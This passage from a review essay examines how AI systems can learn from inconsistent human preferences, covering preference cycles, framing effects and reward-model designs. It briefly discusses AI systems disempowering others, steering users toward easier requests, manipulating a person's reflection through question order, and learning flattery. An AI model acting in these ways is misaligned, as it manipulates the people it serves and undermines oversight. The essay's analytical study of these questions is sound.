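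People also have preferences about their preferences, and the plan uses these to adjust the weights. Suppose the smoker's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 3 and her concern for her health has a weight of 2, but she also wishes that cravings had less power over her. If the plan halves the weight of the desire to 1.5 because of this wish, her concern for her health now outweighs it.

This avoids the impossibility result because it uses more than behaviour, but someone has to decide which mental states count as preferences and how to combine them. Armstrong accepts this and describes the result as constructed by the AI rather than discovered. The result can depend on the details of those decisions. If the smoker's wish reduced the craving by a quarter instead of a half, the craving's weight would be 2.25 and she would go on smoking. Armstrong hopes that any reasonable way of combining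 preferences will at least avoid disasters, since the sum also includes people's strong preferences against them. That is plausible for outcomes nearly everyone dreads, but it gives little guidance on ordinary moral conflicts.

The plan is also largely untested. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and notes that the example suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Short questions are also where framing effects occur. An AI that asks about lives saved and then about deaths will find two strong partial preferences that conflict, and will need a further reason to give one more weight.

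### Is there a rational person inside?

Economists faced a similar problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on irrelevant features of the situation. Many responded by trying to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without the distortion, an approach known as preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, where the shell causes the mistakes and the agent knows what the person really wants. Psychologists can describe the mechanisms in the shell, but nobody explains how the inner agent works, and its rationality is "simply taken as given".

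One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and the students may not have had a prior value for the mug that the experiment could distort.

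In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. The time of choosing is no reason to want a different snack next week. Yet a worker who thought harder wouldn't necessarily discover whether they "really" wanted the apple or the Mars bar. Infante and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat such choices as errors of reasoning.

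They accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers want to pay less, and prices provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Moral dilemmas rarely have such a standard.

The criticism applies directly to the model Evans and colleagues use, in which a person has a fixed utility function but departs from it because of temptation, false beliefs and noise. That may fairly describe someone who is trying to quit smoking and says so. It is much less convincing for someone deciding whether to gamble with 600 lives, who may have had no view before hearing the question. Armstrong's plan is less vulnerable because he doesn't claim that a consistent utility function already exists.

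Defenders of purification have replied that they don't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences don't have to come from a hidden process in the person's mind. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues also conceded that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their targets, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

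The structural account answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug. A student's attitudes would be consistent if the student valued it at $3.12 in both situations, at $7.12 in both, or at $5 in both. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and explains why theorists disagree about such cases. Some insist that what is good for a person can't depend on irrelevant context, and others that the person's own choices have authority. It is hard to maintain both when choices change with context.

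### Letting people resolve their own conflicts

Perhaps people should settle the matter themselves. The philosopher John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, a process in which someone compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises either until they fit together. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a very capable AI would do something similar on humanity's behalf. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

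Both ideas leave people with authority over their own values and could correct errors that no outsider could identify. But Armstrong and Mindermann regard reflective equilibrium as too loosely defined to guide a learner. They also point out that people's views about their own rationality are unstable. In a study of the Allais lotteries, psychologists argued for one answer, and some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational.

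*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when people have to confront a moral conflict directly. It used two versions of the runaway boxcar problem. In one, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar, killing one worker and saving three. In the other, flipping a switch drops a man into the boxcar's path, killing him and saving five. Some of the 300 participants considered only one version. The rest faced both at once and could flip either switch or neither, but didn't have time to flip both.

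| | Drop the man | Divert the boxcar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop alone | 41% | – | 59% |
| Divert alone | – | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both together | 44.7% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Diverting the boxcar was by far the more popular action when people considered each version alone, but the least popular option when they saw both. Part of this decline is consistent with stable values, because someone who wants to save as many people as possible will divert the boxcar if that is the only way to save anyone, but drop the man if that saves more.

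Stable values can't explain all of it, though. Each person was randomly assigned to one condition, so the groups should be comparable. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the three options, at most about 41 per cent would drop the man when both switches were available, and at most about 24.5 per cent would do nothing. At least 34.5 per cent would then divert the boxcar, almost twice as many as did. The same calculation for the two versions of a second experiment gives shortfalls of 23 and 16 percentage points, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

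Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who face a conflict look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" and "never kill" are easy to state. Someone who defends diverting but not dropping needs the subtler principle that killing a person as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. Few people can put this into words, even if it guides their judgment. Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that joint judgment may divide people into "two opposite hardline camps", one that always accepts killing to save more people and one that never does.

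In the second experiment, the researchers told the people who did nothing to assume that their first choice was unavailable. Of these 62 people, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. Their refusal to act may therefore have been partly a way to avoid a difficult decision.

It's unclear whether people's answers improved when they saw the cases together. They may have noticed that their earlier distinction between means and side effects had no good basis. But many philosophers defend that distinction, and people may have dropped it only because they couldn't explain it. If so, making people resolve their inconsistencies favours the values that are easiest to explain, and an AI that learned from their answers would miss the others.

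### Several places to stop

Reflection can also lead the same person to different conclusions. Suppose someone is inclined to believe that it is right to divert the boxcar, that it is wrong to drop the man, and that there is no important moral difference between the two. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three together are not. If the person considers them one at a time and rejects any that conflicts with what they have already accepted, they will reject whichever belief they consider last.

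| Belief considered last | Where the person ends up |
|---|---|
| It is right to divert the boxcar | Do neither |
| It is wrong to drop the man | Do both, because more people live |
| The cases are morally alike | Divert but don't drop, because the difference matters |

There are six possible orders, and two lead to each of the three results. Each result is coherent, and the person could sincerely endorse any of them. Asking whether they are satisfied with their values wouldn't reveal that another order would have left them just as satisfied with different values.

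Real people don't follow such a strict rule. Because order changes their verdicts on diverting more than on dropping, some endpoints are probably more likely than others. A defender of reflective equilibrium could also reply that this person stopped too soon, and that with more time they could reconsider the belief they rejected alongside the others. They might then reach the same conclusion from all six orders, but the method doesn't guarantee it, and the order of the cases still affects even philosophers with settled opinions on them.

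Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses this, because the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. An AI could simulate the person reflecting in many different orders and rely on the conclusions that all the orders share. In this example, they share no conclusion about either switch. To run the simulation, the AI must also decide which of the person's tendencies are errors that more knowledge or intelligence would remove, and it can't determine that from behaviour alone.

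If the AI instead guides a real person's reflection, it has to raise the questions in some order. By choosing which belief to raise last, it could lead our imagined person to any of the three conclusions without saying anything false. Armstrong's plan relies on short questions partly because a long conversation gives the questioner more opportunity to create the preferences it is supposed to find.

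## What can a system learn other than one consistent ranking?

A learner that can't tell which of a person's judgments are mistakes doesn't have to correct any of them. It can store them in a form that allows for cycles, gaps or changes of context, and leave open which to follow until it has to act. This preserves information that a single score discards, but someone still has to decide which judgments to follow.

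### A position instead of a score

The simplest way to represent a cycle is to train a model that reads two replies together and predicts which one people will prefer. Its predictions don't have to fit a ranking. But comparing every pair among 100 replies means running the model 4,950 times. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the prediction depends on which reply comes first, so the model would add an order effect of its own to the human inconsistencies it is meant to capture.

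Their General Preference Model reads each reply once and gives it a list of numbers. In the smallest version there are two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that people prefer reply i to reply j are

score(i over j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

Swapping the replies changes only the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of presentation can't matter. If y is 1 for every reply, the formula becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If y varies, the replies can be points on a circle of radius 1. Each reply then beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. If the frank, tactful and practical replies are a third of a turn apart, anticlockwise in that order, frank beats tactful, tactful beats practical, and practical beats frank, each 70 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.87). The model can also strengthen or weaken these preferences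 for a particular prompt, and longer lists of numbers allow more complicated patterns.

To test the model, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of artificial cycles from a dataset that grades replies on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent right. Their comparison of the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing is a little harsh, because no ranking can get more than two of the three choices in a cycle right. They also tested on new pairs from the training dataset, so the result shows that the model can store cycles but not that it can predict them in unfamiliar replies.

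The gains on ordinary data are smaller and harder to interpret. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model as the base, and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with a larger one. This test checks separate pairs against known answers, so the improvement may have nothing to do with cycles. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train chatbots in four set-ups. By the final round, the chatbots trained with the new model beat a reference chatbot more often than those trained with the other kind in all four. In one set-up, the win rates were 48.3 and 44.2 per cent. But the chatbots trained with the new model also wrote longer answers, which automated judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, they did worse in all four set-ups, and the win rates in the same example became 37.7 and 42.2 per cent.

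### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The two-number version can't represent the results of the patient study, in which majorities preferred group E to every other group. Three of those groups, A, B and C, form a cycle, so their points must be spread around the whole circle. No point can have all three within the half-turn ahead of it, so E can't beat them all. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists of numbers help, but that for any fixed length there is some cycle the model can't represent together with an option that beats everything in it.

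The paper's remedy is to give each reply an ordinary score as well, and to add the difference between the scores to the cyclic term:

log-odds(i over j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic term

The cyclic term has a maximum size, so an option with a high enough score beats all the others. This resembles the Hodge decomposition, except that the model learns the score and the cyclic term during training. In artificial data where one reply beats three others that form a cycle, accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent before rising to 100. A model that had learned only that one reply dominates would get the three pairs containing it right and, on average, half of the other three by chance, which gives 75 per cent.

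On RewardBench 2, the combined model scored 57.6 per cent with a small base model and 71.0 with a larger one, 1.2 and 0.9 points ahead of the best alternative. Gains this small may depend heavily on design details. In one version of the larger model, removing a constraint that the theory calls for raised accuracy by 0.6 points. The model also doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part. In theory, the replies' positions in the cyclic part should average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the cyclic part to measure how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

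### Choosing when every option loses to another

A system can't simply pick the best reply from a cycle, because each one loses to another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the choice as a game. Two players each submit a reply, and a randomly chosen person decides which is better. A player may also randomize, for example by submitting the frank reply half the time and the tactful one half the time. The aim is to find a strategy π* that does as well as possible against its most dangerous rival:

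π* = the π that maximizes the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

No other strategy can beat this one more than half the time. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In an evenly balanced cycle of three replies, the equilibrium is to give each one a third of the time. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to work on voting from the 1960s onwards, where it has names such as "minimax winner".

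In the patient study, the equilibrium is to choose treatment for E whenever it is available. This is a new calculation from Voorhoeve and colleagues' data and doesn't appear in their paper.

If the treatment for E runs out, B beats C by 7 votes, C beats D by 3, and D beats B by 41. The equilibrium picks each of these groups with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. It picks C about 80 per cent of the time, D 14 per cent and B 6 per cent, and never picks A. A single score picks D every time. The table shows how likely a randomly chosen participant is to prefer each strategy's pick to a fixed rival.

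| Fixed rival | Equilibrium | Always D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 68% |
| B | 50% | 76% |
| C | 50% | 48% |

The equilibrium guarantees at least 50 per cent against any rival, while D falls to 48 per cent against C. But the equilibrium does much worse than D against both A and B. It's hard to see why a health service should accept that to gain two percentage points against C, since it has no opponent looking for the option most likely to beat its choice.

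Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a single score to small changes in the population. In their example, a slight shift in the mix of raters changes which reply the score favours but hardly changes the equilibrium. In the patient study, however, the equilibrium is more sensitive. If two of the 41 participants who preferred C to D changed their minds, D would beat every remaining group, and the equilibrium would jump from choosing D 14 per cent of the time to always choosing it. The single score would pick D before and after. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the system's starting point, which would soften such jumps.

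The equilibrium does have a clear advantage over the fitted scores when a group is duplicated. Adding another group exactly like C to the patient study reversed the order of A and B in the fitted scores. At the equilibrium, the two identical groups would share C's 80 per cent, and the chances of choosing B and D would stay the same.

Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarizing text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version's summaries to those of ordinary RLHF 59.8 per cent of the time. The result depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely the system's practice opponent resembles the original system. At other values the figure ranged from 15 to 56 per cent, and it was lowest when the opponent was the original system itself. They warn that the comparison isn't fair and wasn't meant to show that either method is better.

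The drawback of this approach is that the same question can get different answers. This matters little for a chatbot, whose replies already vary, but choosing patients by lottery is harder to defend. A lottery can be fair when people have equal claims, but C's 80 per cent reflects how heavily D beats B, not the strength of anyone's claim. A learner that preserves every cycle will also preserve those that come from mistakes. The equilibrium here relies on the three-vote majority for C over D, one of the choices between neighbouring groups that Voorhoeve and colleagues distrust.

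### Leaving comparisons open

A cycle may also be a sign that people have no settled view of some of the pairs in it. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley defends a version of this idea, starting from proofs in population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. The proofs show that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a handful of very plausible conditions, because the conditions together require a cycle. One condition is that a huge population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

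Eckersley argues that learning from people doesn't solve this problem, because supervisors who hold these convictions will make choices that form the same cycle when they compare options two at a time. Eckersley also argues that programming a system to drop one of the conditions would be irresponsible when people disagree so much about which one to drop. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should leave some comparisons open.

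A system that leaves comparisons open has to withdraw at least two judgments from every cycle. If it keeps A over B and B over C, transitivity commits it to A over C, so it can't treat A and C as unranked. In the patient study, where the three cycles overlap, a system that keeps as many majority verdicts as possible has to withdraw three. According to another new calculation, there are three ways to do this, and all of them leave E on top. The last column shows which groups remain if E is unavailable.

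| Comparisons left open | Verdicts kept among A to D | Groups that no kept verdict rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | C over A, D over A, D over B | C and D |
| A–B, B–C, B–D | C over D, C over A, D over A | B and C |
| A–C, B–C, C–D | D over A, D over B, A over B | C and D |

The developer therefore still has to decide which verdicts to withdraw. The first row lists withdrawing the choices between neighbouring groups, which is the best option if Voorhoeve and colleagues are right about why people made them. But that reason comes from psychology, and the votes alone give no grounds for preferring this option.

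The system must then choose between C and D. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search harder for an option that is clearly better, treat the remaining options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but concedes that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing would be the worst response here, because both groups would stay ill. Asking a person makes sense if that person has a view or the authority to decide, but participants split 41 to 38 on this question. A system that leaves comparisons open may therefore be indecisive, and sometimes the delay does more harm than either choice would.

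Eckersley's second proposal replaces the gaps with probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that one option is better than another. The system acts when the option most likely to be best leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise asks. Any ranking must contradict at least one judgment in a cycle, so the chances that the individual judgments are wrong must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of three, at least one judgment must therefore have at least a one in three chance of being wrong.

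Longer cycles require much less doubt about each comparison. The series of 26 increasingly long and mild pains involves 25 comparisons between neighbours and one between the two ends. At least one of these must be wrong, but a system could still be about 96 per cent sure of each. This is closer to how most people experience the series than any single ranking, because they are confident of every comparison.

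Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain about their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain systems will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. If this is true, it is a strong reason to prefer a ranking with gaps. But Eckersley offers no proof, and a system could be unsure how to weigh health against education but sure that more power would help it with both.

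### Keeping only what holds in every frame

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for comparing options when a person's choices change with wording, order or other features of the situation. Under this rule, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose a student would pay up to $3.12 for a coffee mug but, once given it, wouldn't sell it for less than $7.12. Under the rule, the mug is better for this student than $3 and worse than $8. The rule doesn't rank the mug against $5, so the system doesn't have to decide which of the student's two prices is the mistake. In the disease problem, the rule would keep the preferences of people who gave the same answer to both wordings and leave the options unranked for everyone else. The original results suggest that at least half of people would have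 no ranking.

The rule also removes cycles. Take the dean's candidate, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when she sees two contracts at a time. Suppose she picks A when she sees all three. She has then chosen A when C was available and C when A was available, so the rule leaves those two unranked and keeps the other two preferences. Only one pair is unranked, whereas Eckersley's theorem requires two, because Bernheim and Rangel don't require transitivity. A can be above B and B above C without A being above C. If she must choose from all three, A is the only option with nothing ranked above it, so an assistant following the rule would choose A for her. If only A and C are on offer, the rule gives no answer.

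Considering more frames can only remove preferences, so anyone who dislikes a preference can delete it by finding a wording that makes people answer differently. The obvious defence is to exclude frames that confuse or manipulate people, but then someone has to decide which frames those are. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that correcting preferences requires deciding which conditions are merely "ancillary", and that this depends on judgments about what is good for people, which can't come from the preferences themselves. For example, if the rule treated the number of apples in the basket as a mere frame, it would discard the polite guest's preferences along with the confused ones.

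### Letting the context decide

A system can also record the context and let its answer vary with it. A reward model already does this to some extent, because it scores each reply together with the prompt. But the prompt includes the wording as well as the facts. A model that faithfully learned people's answers to the disease problem would change its recommendation with the wording, so anyone who wanted a particular recommendation could get it by rewording the question. To prevent this, the developer has to decide that answers should depend on facts such as whether soldiers volunteered, but not on wording.

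*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proposes a way to make such adjustments explicit. Its system gives each ethical theory a weight, or credence, based on how many people support it, and changes the weights to suit the situation. In the paper's example, a robot in a burning hospital can fight the fire in only one of two rooms. One contains insulin that could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the other an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, has a weight of 0.6, and deontology, which judges them by rules, has 0.4.

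Because the robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight on utilitarianism for the insulin room by 0.1, which gives 0.06. Rescaling the two weights to add up to 1 gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. The weights for the patient's room don't change, because the outcome there is clear. Saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3. The weighted total is then 0.13 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Without the adjustment, it would still have saved the patient, by 1.2 to 0.6.

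Oddly, this flexibility can lead the robot to choose an option that all its theories rank lower. Suppose the robot instead weighs two versions of utilitarianism. One rates the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and the other rates them at 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin higher. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, the totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. The robot therefore saves the patient, which violates the weak Pareto principle that a system must follow a unanimous preference.

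Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although each department admitted a larger share of women. This happened because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. But the analogy arguably weakens their defense, because the comparisons within departments were more informative than the combined figure, which was misleading. A system could avoid the problem by adjusting the weights once for the whole situation and applying the same weights to both rooms, though someone would still have to choose numbers like the 0.1.

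Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different worry about systems that operate across many contexts. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points on an easy request but only 6 on a hard one. If it tries to maximize its total over time, it has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for easier things. Adding up the scores turns its separate preferences for each request into a single ranking of whole conversations.

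Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system complete preferences only within a fixed sequence of contexts. It would try to do each task well, but would have no preference between a future with easy requests and one with hard requests. This adapts Thornley's proposal for systems that don't resist being switched off, and it shows how a gap in a system's preferences can be useful to its designer. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

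### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target. They think a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, just as we judge doctors and accountants by the standards of their profession and not only by what each client wants. They point out that much current training already works this way. When a rater decides which reply is more helpful or less harmful, that judgment is evidence about a standard and may have little to do with what the rater would want as a user.

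On this view, a cycle in the data may show that a standard such as "helpful" combines several considerations that people haven't agreed how to weigh. The remedy would be to clarify the standard rather than look for each rater's hidden ranking.

The ideal they describe for a general-purpose assistant applies directly to people with inconsistent preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values, or that a preference from one context holds in another. It recognizes that some choices are hard and some options may not be comparable. In such cases it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would explain to the woman choosing between two jobs what each would mean for her family and career, and leave the decision to her.

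This is sensible for decisions that belong to one person. It gives less guidance when the choice affects others, as in the patient study, or when the person wants the assistant to act alone. The assistant also has to choose an order and wording for the options, which can influence the person's choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which would give the standards more legitimacy than a developer's private decision. But the negotiators may disagree, and framing can affect their judgments too.

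### Recording reasons

Edelman and colleagues want systems to store the reasons behind preferences, in what they call "thick" models of value. A thin model records only that someone prefers one option to another, so it can't distinguish a person who works long hours out of ambition from one who does so under social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" is also too thin on its own. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the material. Edelman and colleagues count OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, among the approaches that rely on text in this way.

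One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a chatbot to interview people about difficult cases. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for help. The chatbot asks people what they think ChatGPT should pay attention to when it replies, such as whether its words are kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion can still agree on a value, whereas asking which advice they prefer would probably divide them into two camps.

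A thick model can also record that one value improves on another. For example, if honesty and tact conflict, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. In the patient study, such a model could record that someone cares about how many patients recover and how ill the patients are. It could treat "the difference looked too small to matter" as a fact about how that person chose, not as something they value.

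To do this, the model needs a rule about what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare such rules to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but not their content. Some of their examples limit content too. One approach they describe accepts only what is part of living well and excludes mere means, such as getting rich. Someone who values wealth for its own sake could reasonably object that this rule isn't neutral. A method based on interviews also favours values that people can put into words, and Barak-Corren and colleagues found signs that some moral distinctions disappear when people have to look for a principle they can state. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

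### Aspirations instead of preferences

All these approaches try to represent more of what people think, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI shouldn't learn some of it. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they often reward flattery and agreement when they rate replies. A system that learned faithfully from these ratings would reproduce a weakness the raters themselves reject.

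Kazeev and Phan extend the argument to values that entire populations hold. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. In another, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide thought that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan don't blame people for adapting to corrupt institutions, but they argue that an AI that learned to help with bribery would keep those institutions going.

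They propose a minimum standard for every system. The system should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Local preferences can't override this standard, but they can settle matters of style, such as language and formality, and trade-offs in which neither side violates the standard, such as growth against conservation.

Honesty is a limit rather than a goal to weigh against others, because a lie can sometimes produce a better outcome. For example, patients may take their medicine more reliably if a doctor exaggerates how well it works. A system that weighed honesty against results would learn to deceive people for their own good. Taken literally, this limit conflicts with the continuity axiom, because no benefit could justify even a small risk of a lie. In practice, Kazeev and Phan accept some compromise on how strictly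 to enforce it.

Critics can object that this standard expresses one culture's values and gives authority to whoever writes it. Kazeev and Phan reply that its parts can be checked against something other than opinion. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its results. This reply is good for accuracy but weaker for competence, because someone has to choose which results matter, and the two concede that this choice can be a trade-off between values.

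Kazeev and Phan's position helps most when a person would disown one side of their inconsistency, as with flattery. It doesn't settle the cases that gave learners the most trouble. Treating C and treating D are both lawful, and a system can be honest and accurate about either. Someone can also aspire to help both the sickest and as many people as possible. By Kazeev and Phan's own test, these are legitimate trade-offs, so the system has to go back to people's judgments to resolve them.

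## Do AI systems trained on human judgments turn out consistent?

A reward model can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, but a chatbot trained with a reward model can still contradict itself. In recent studies, some language models changed their verdicts when the wording changed, and some gave the same firm verdict almost every time on cases that divide people. One model can do both, because "coherent" covers several properties.

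| Property | How to test for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Ask the same question many times | The answers may form a cycle, the same one every time |
| Stability under rewording | Change the words but not the facts | The system may ignore facts that should matter |
| Transitivity | Compare several options in pairs | The ranking may change with the format of the question |
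| Steady errors | Check whether mistakes lean in one direction | Steady errors are still errors |
| Pursuit of one goal | Watch what the system does over a long task | The goal may be a bad one |

### Three versions of one question

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) used four cases to test whether a language model can stick to one moral outlook. In one case, a woman with dementia who is in her last days asks every morning where her husband is, although he died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each case, the researchers wrote three questions that stressed duties, three that stressed consequences and three that stressed character. They put the 36 questions to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, small models released between 2023 and 2025. AI agents and human annotators translated the replies into formal logic,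 and the researchers looked for contradictions between replies to the same case under the same outlook.

They report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. The highest rate comes from the questions about duty in the dementia case, where seven of nine pairs of replies conflicted. Across all 108 pairs in their tables, 19 (18 per cent) conflicted. Llama produced ten of the conflicts, GPT-OSS five and Mistral four.

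Even 18 per cent may overstate the inconsistency. In one worked example, Llama's first answer was that whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences, and a later answer was that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but a person could accept both. The questions also differed in meaning. One was whether it was right to lie and another was whether it was right to tell the truth, so a consistent adviser could answer them differently.

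### How far framing moves a model

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Framing Matters*. Their benchmark contains 24,070 two-option scenarios drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between roles such as parent and employee. They recorded which option a model chose, then rewrote the scenario to favour the other one. Some versions used value-laden language. Others described the rejected option more vividly, or presented its consequences as immediate and the chosen option's as distant.

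The table shows how often each model changed its decision. The figures in brackets are for neutral paraphrases, which changed the words without favouring either side.

| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden language | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
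| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The neutral paraphrases serve as a comparison group. Llama changed about 40 per cent of its decisions under value-laden language, but it also changed 18 per cent under neutral paraphrases. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than neutral ones. The researchers always pushed against the model's first choice, so the table shows something close to a worst case.

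Some of the remaining flips may be reasonable. Hwang and colleagues say their rewriting preserves the facts, and an automated check mostly supported this. But in one of their examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone reading only the second description would have less reason to remove the post.

Value-laden language also affected commercial models, changing 30.5 per cent of GPT-4o mini's decisions and 40.6 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B changed 86.1 per cent of its decisions, averaged over all three kinds of rewriting. That figure is hard to trust as a measure of framing, because it was almost the same for all three kinds, even though one of them, vividness, barely affected the smaller models. More than half of the changed decisions also involved only a small change in the model's probabilities.

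The researchers also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to evaluate the options objectively, but all three became less consistent, changing more than half of their decisions. Part of the increase in changed decisions may come from the instruction itself, which also altered the models' answers to the original wording.

Their own method, VALIGN, changes the model's internal activity. They ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, record the resulting pattern of activity, and add that pattern whenever the model decides a case. They also remove patterns associated with urgency and vividness, and instruct the model to let its core values guide it. Overall, flips fell from 28.6 to 13.2 per cent for Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2 per cent for Mistral, and from 32.3 to 21.1 per cent for Qwen.

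This stability sometimes reduced accuracy. On medical triage, accuracy rose for all three models. On role conflicts, for which the benchmark has a preferred answer, it rose for Qwen but fell by 5 to 14 percentage points for Llama, depending on the framing. Mistral's fell by 19 points under value-laden language. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model's own values may conflict with what the task requires. A model that holds to those values more firmly is harder to manipulate but may also respond less to good reasons.

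### Firm answers to hard cases

Consistency can also come from ignoring what makes a case difficult. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented language models with pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times, and the researchers compared its answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment.

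People went against the majority choice 17.3 per cent of the time. Among the models, the rate ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a separate set of cases, models and people agreed almost completely when one patient had the better claim in every respect. But when cases involved trade-offs that divide people, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected.

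The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did. Most models hardly changed when the option instead read "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Some models were consistent because they followed a very simple rule. In comparisons of eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour younger patients, but could prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

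A standard test of consistency would reward the models for this. Suppose a developer measures how often two answers to the same question agree. If people split 83 to 17 on every case, two people chosen at random would agree 72 per cent of the time, while two answers from Llama would agree more than 99 per cent of the time. A test for cycles has the same bias. Someone who can't rank three patients, and picks at random from each pair, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that ignores the considerations that made the person hesitate, and always picks the younger patient, will never produce a cycle if the patients' ages differ.

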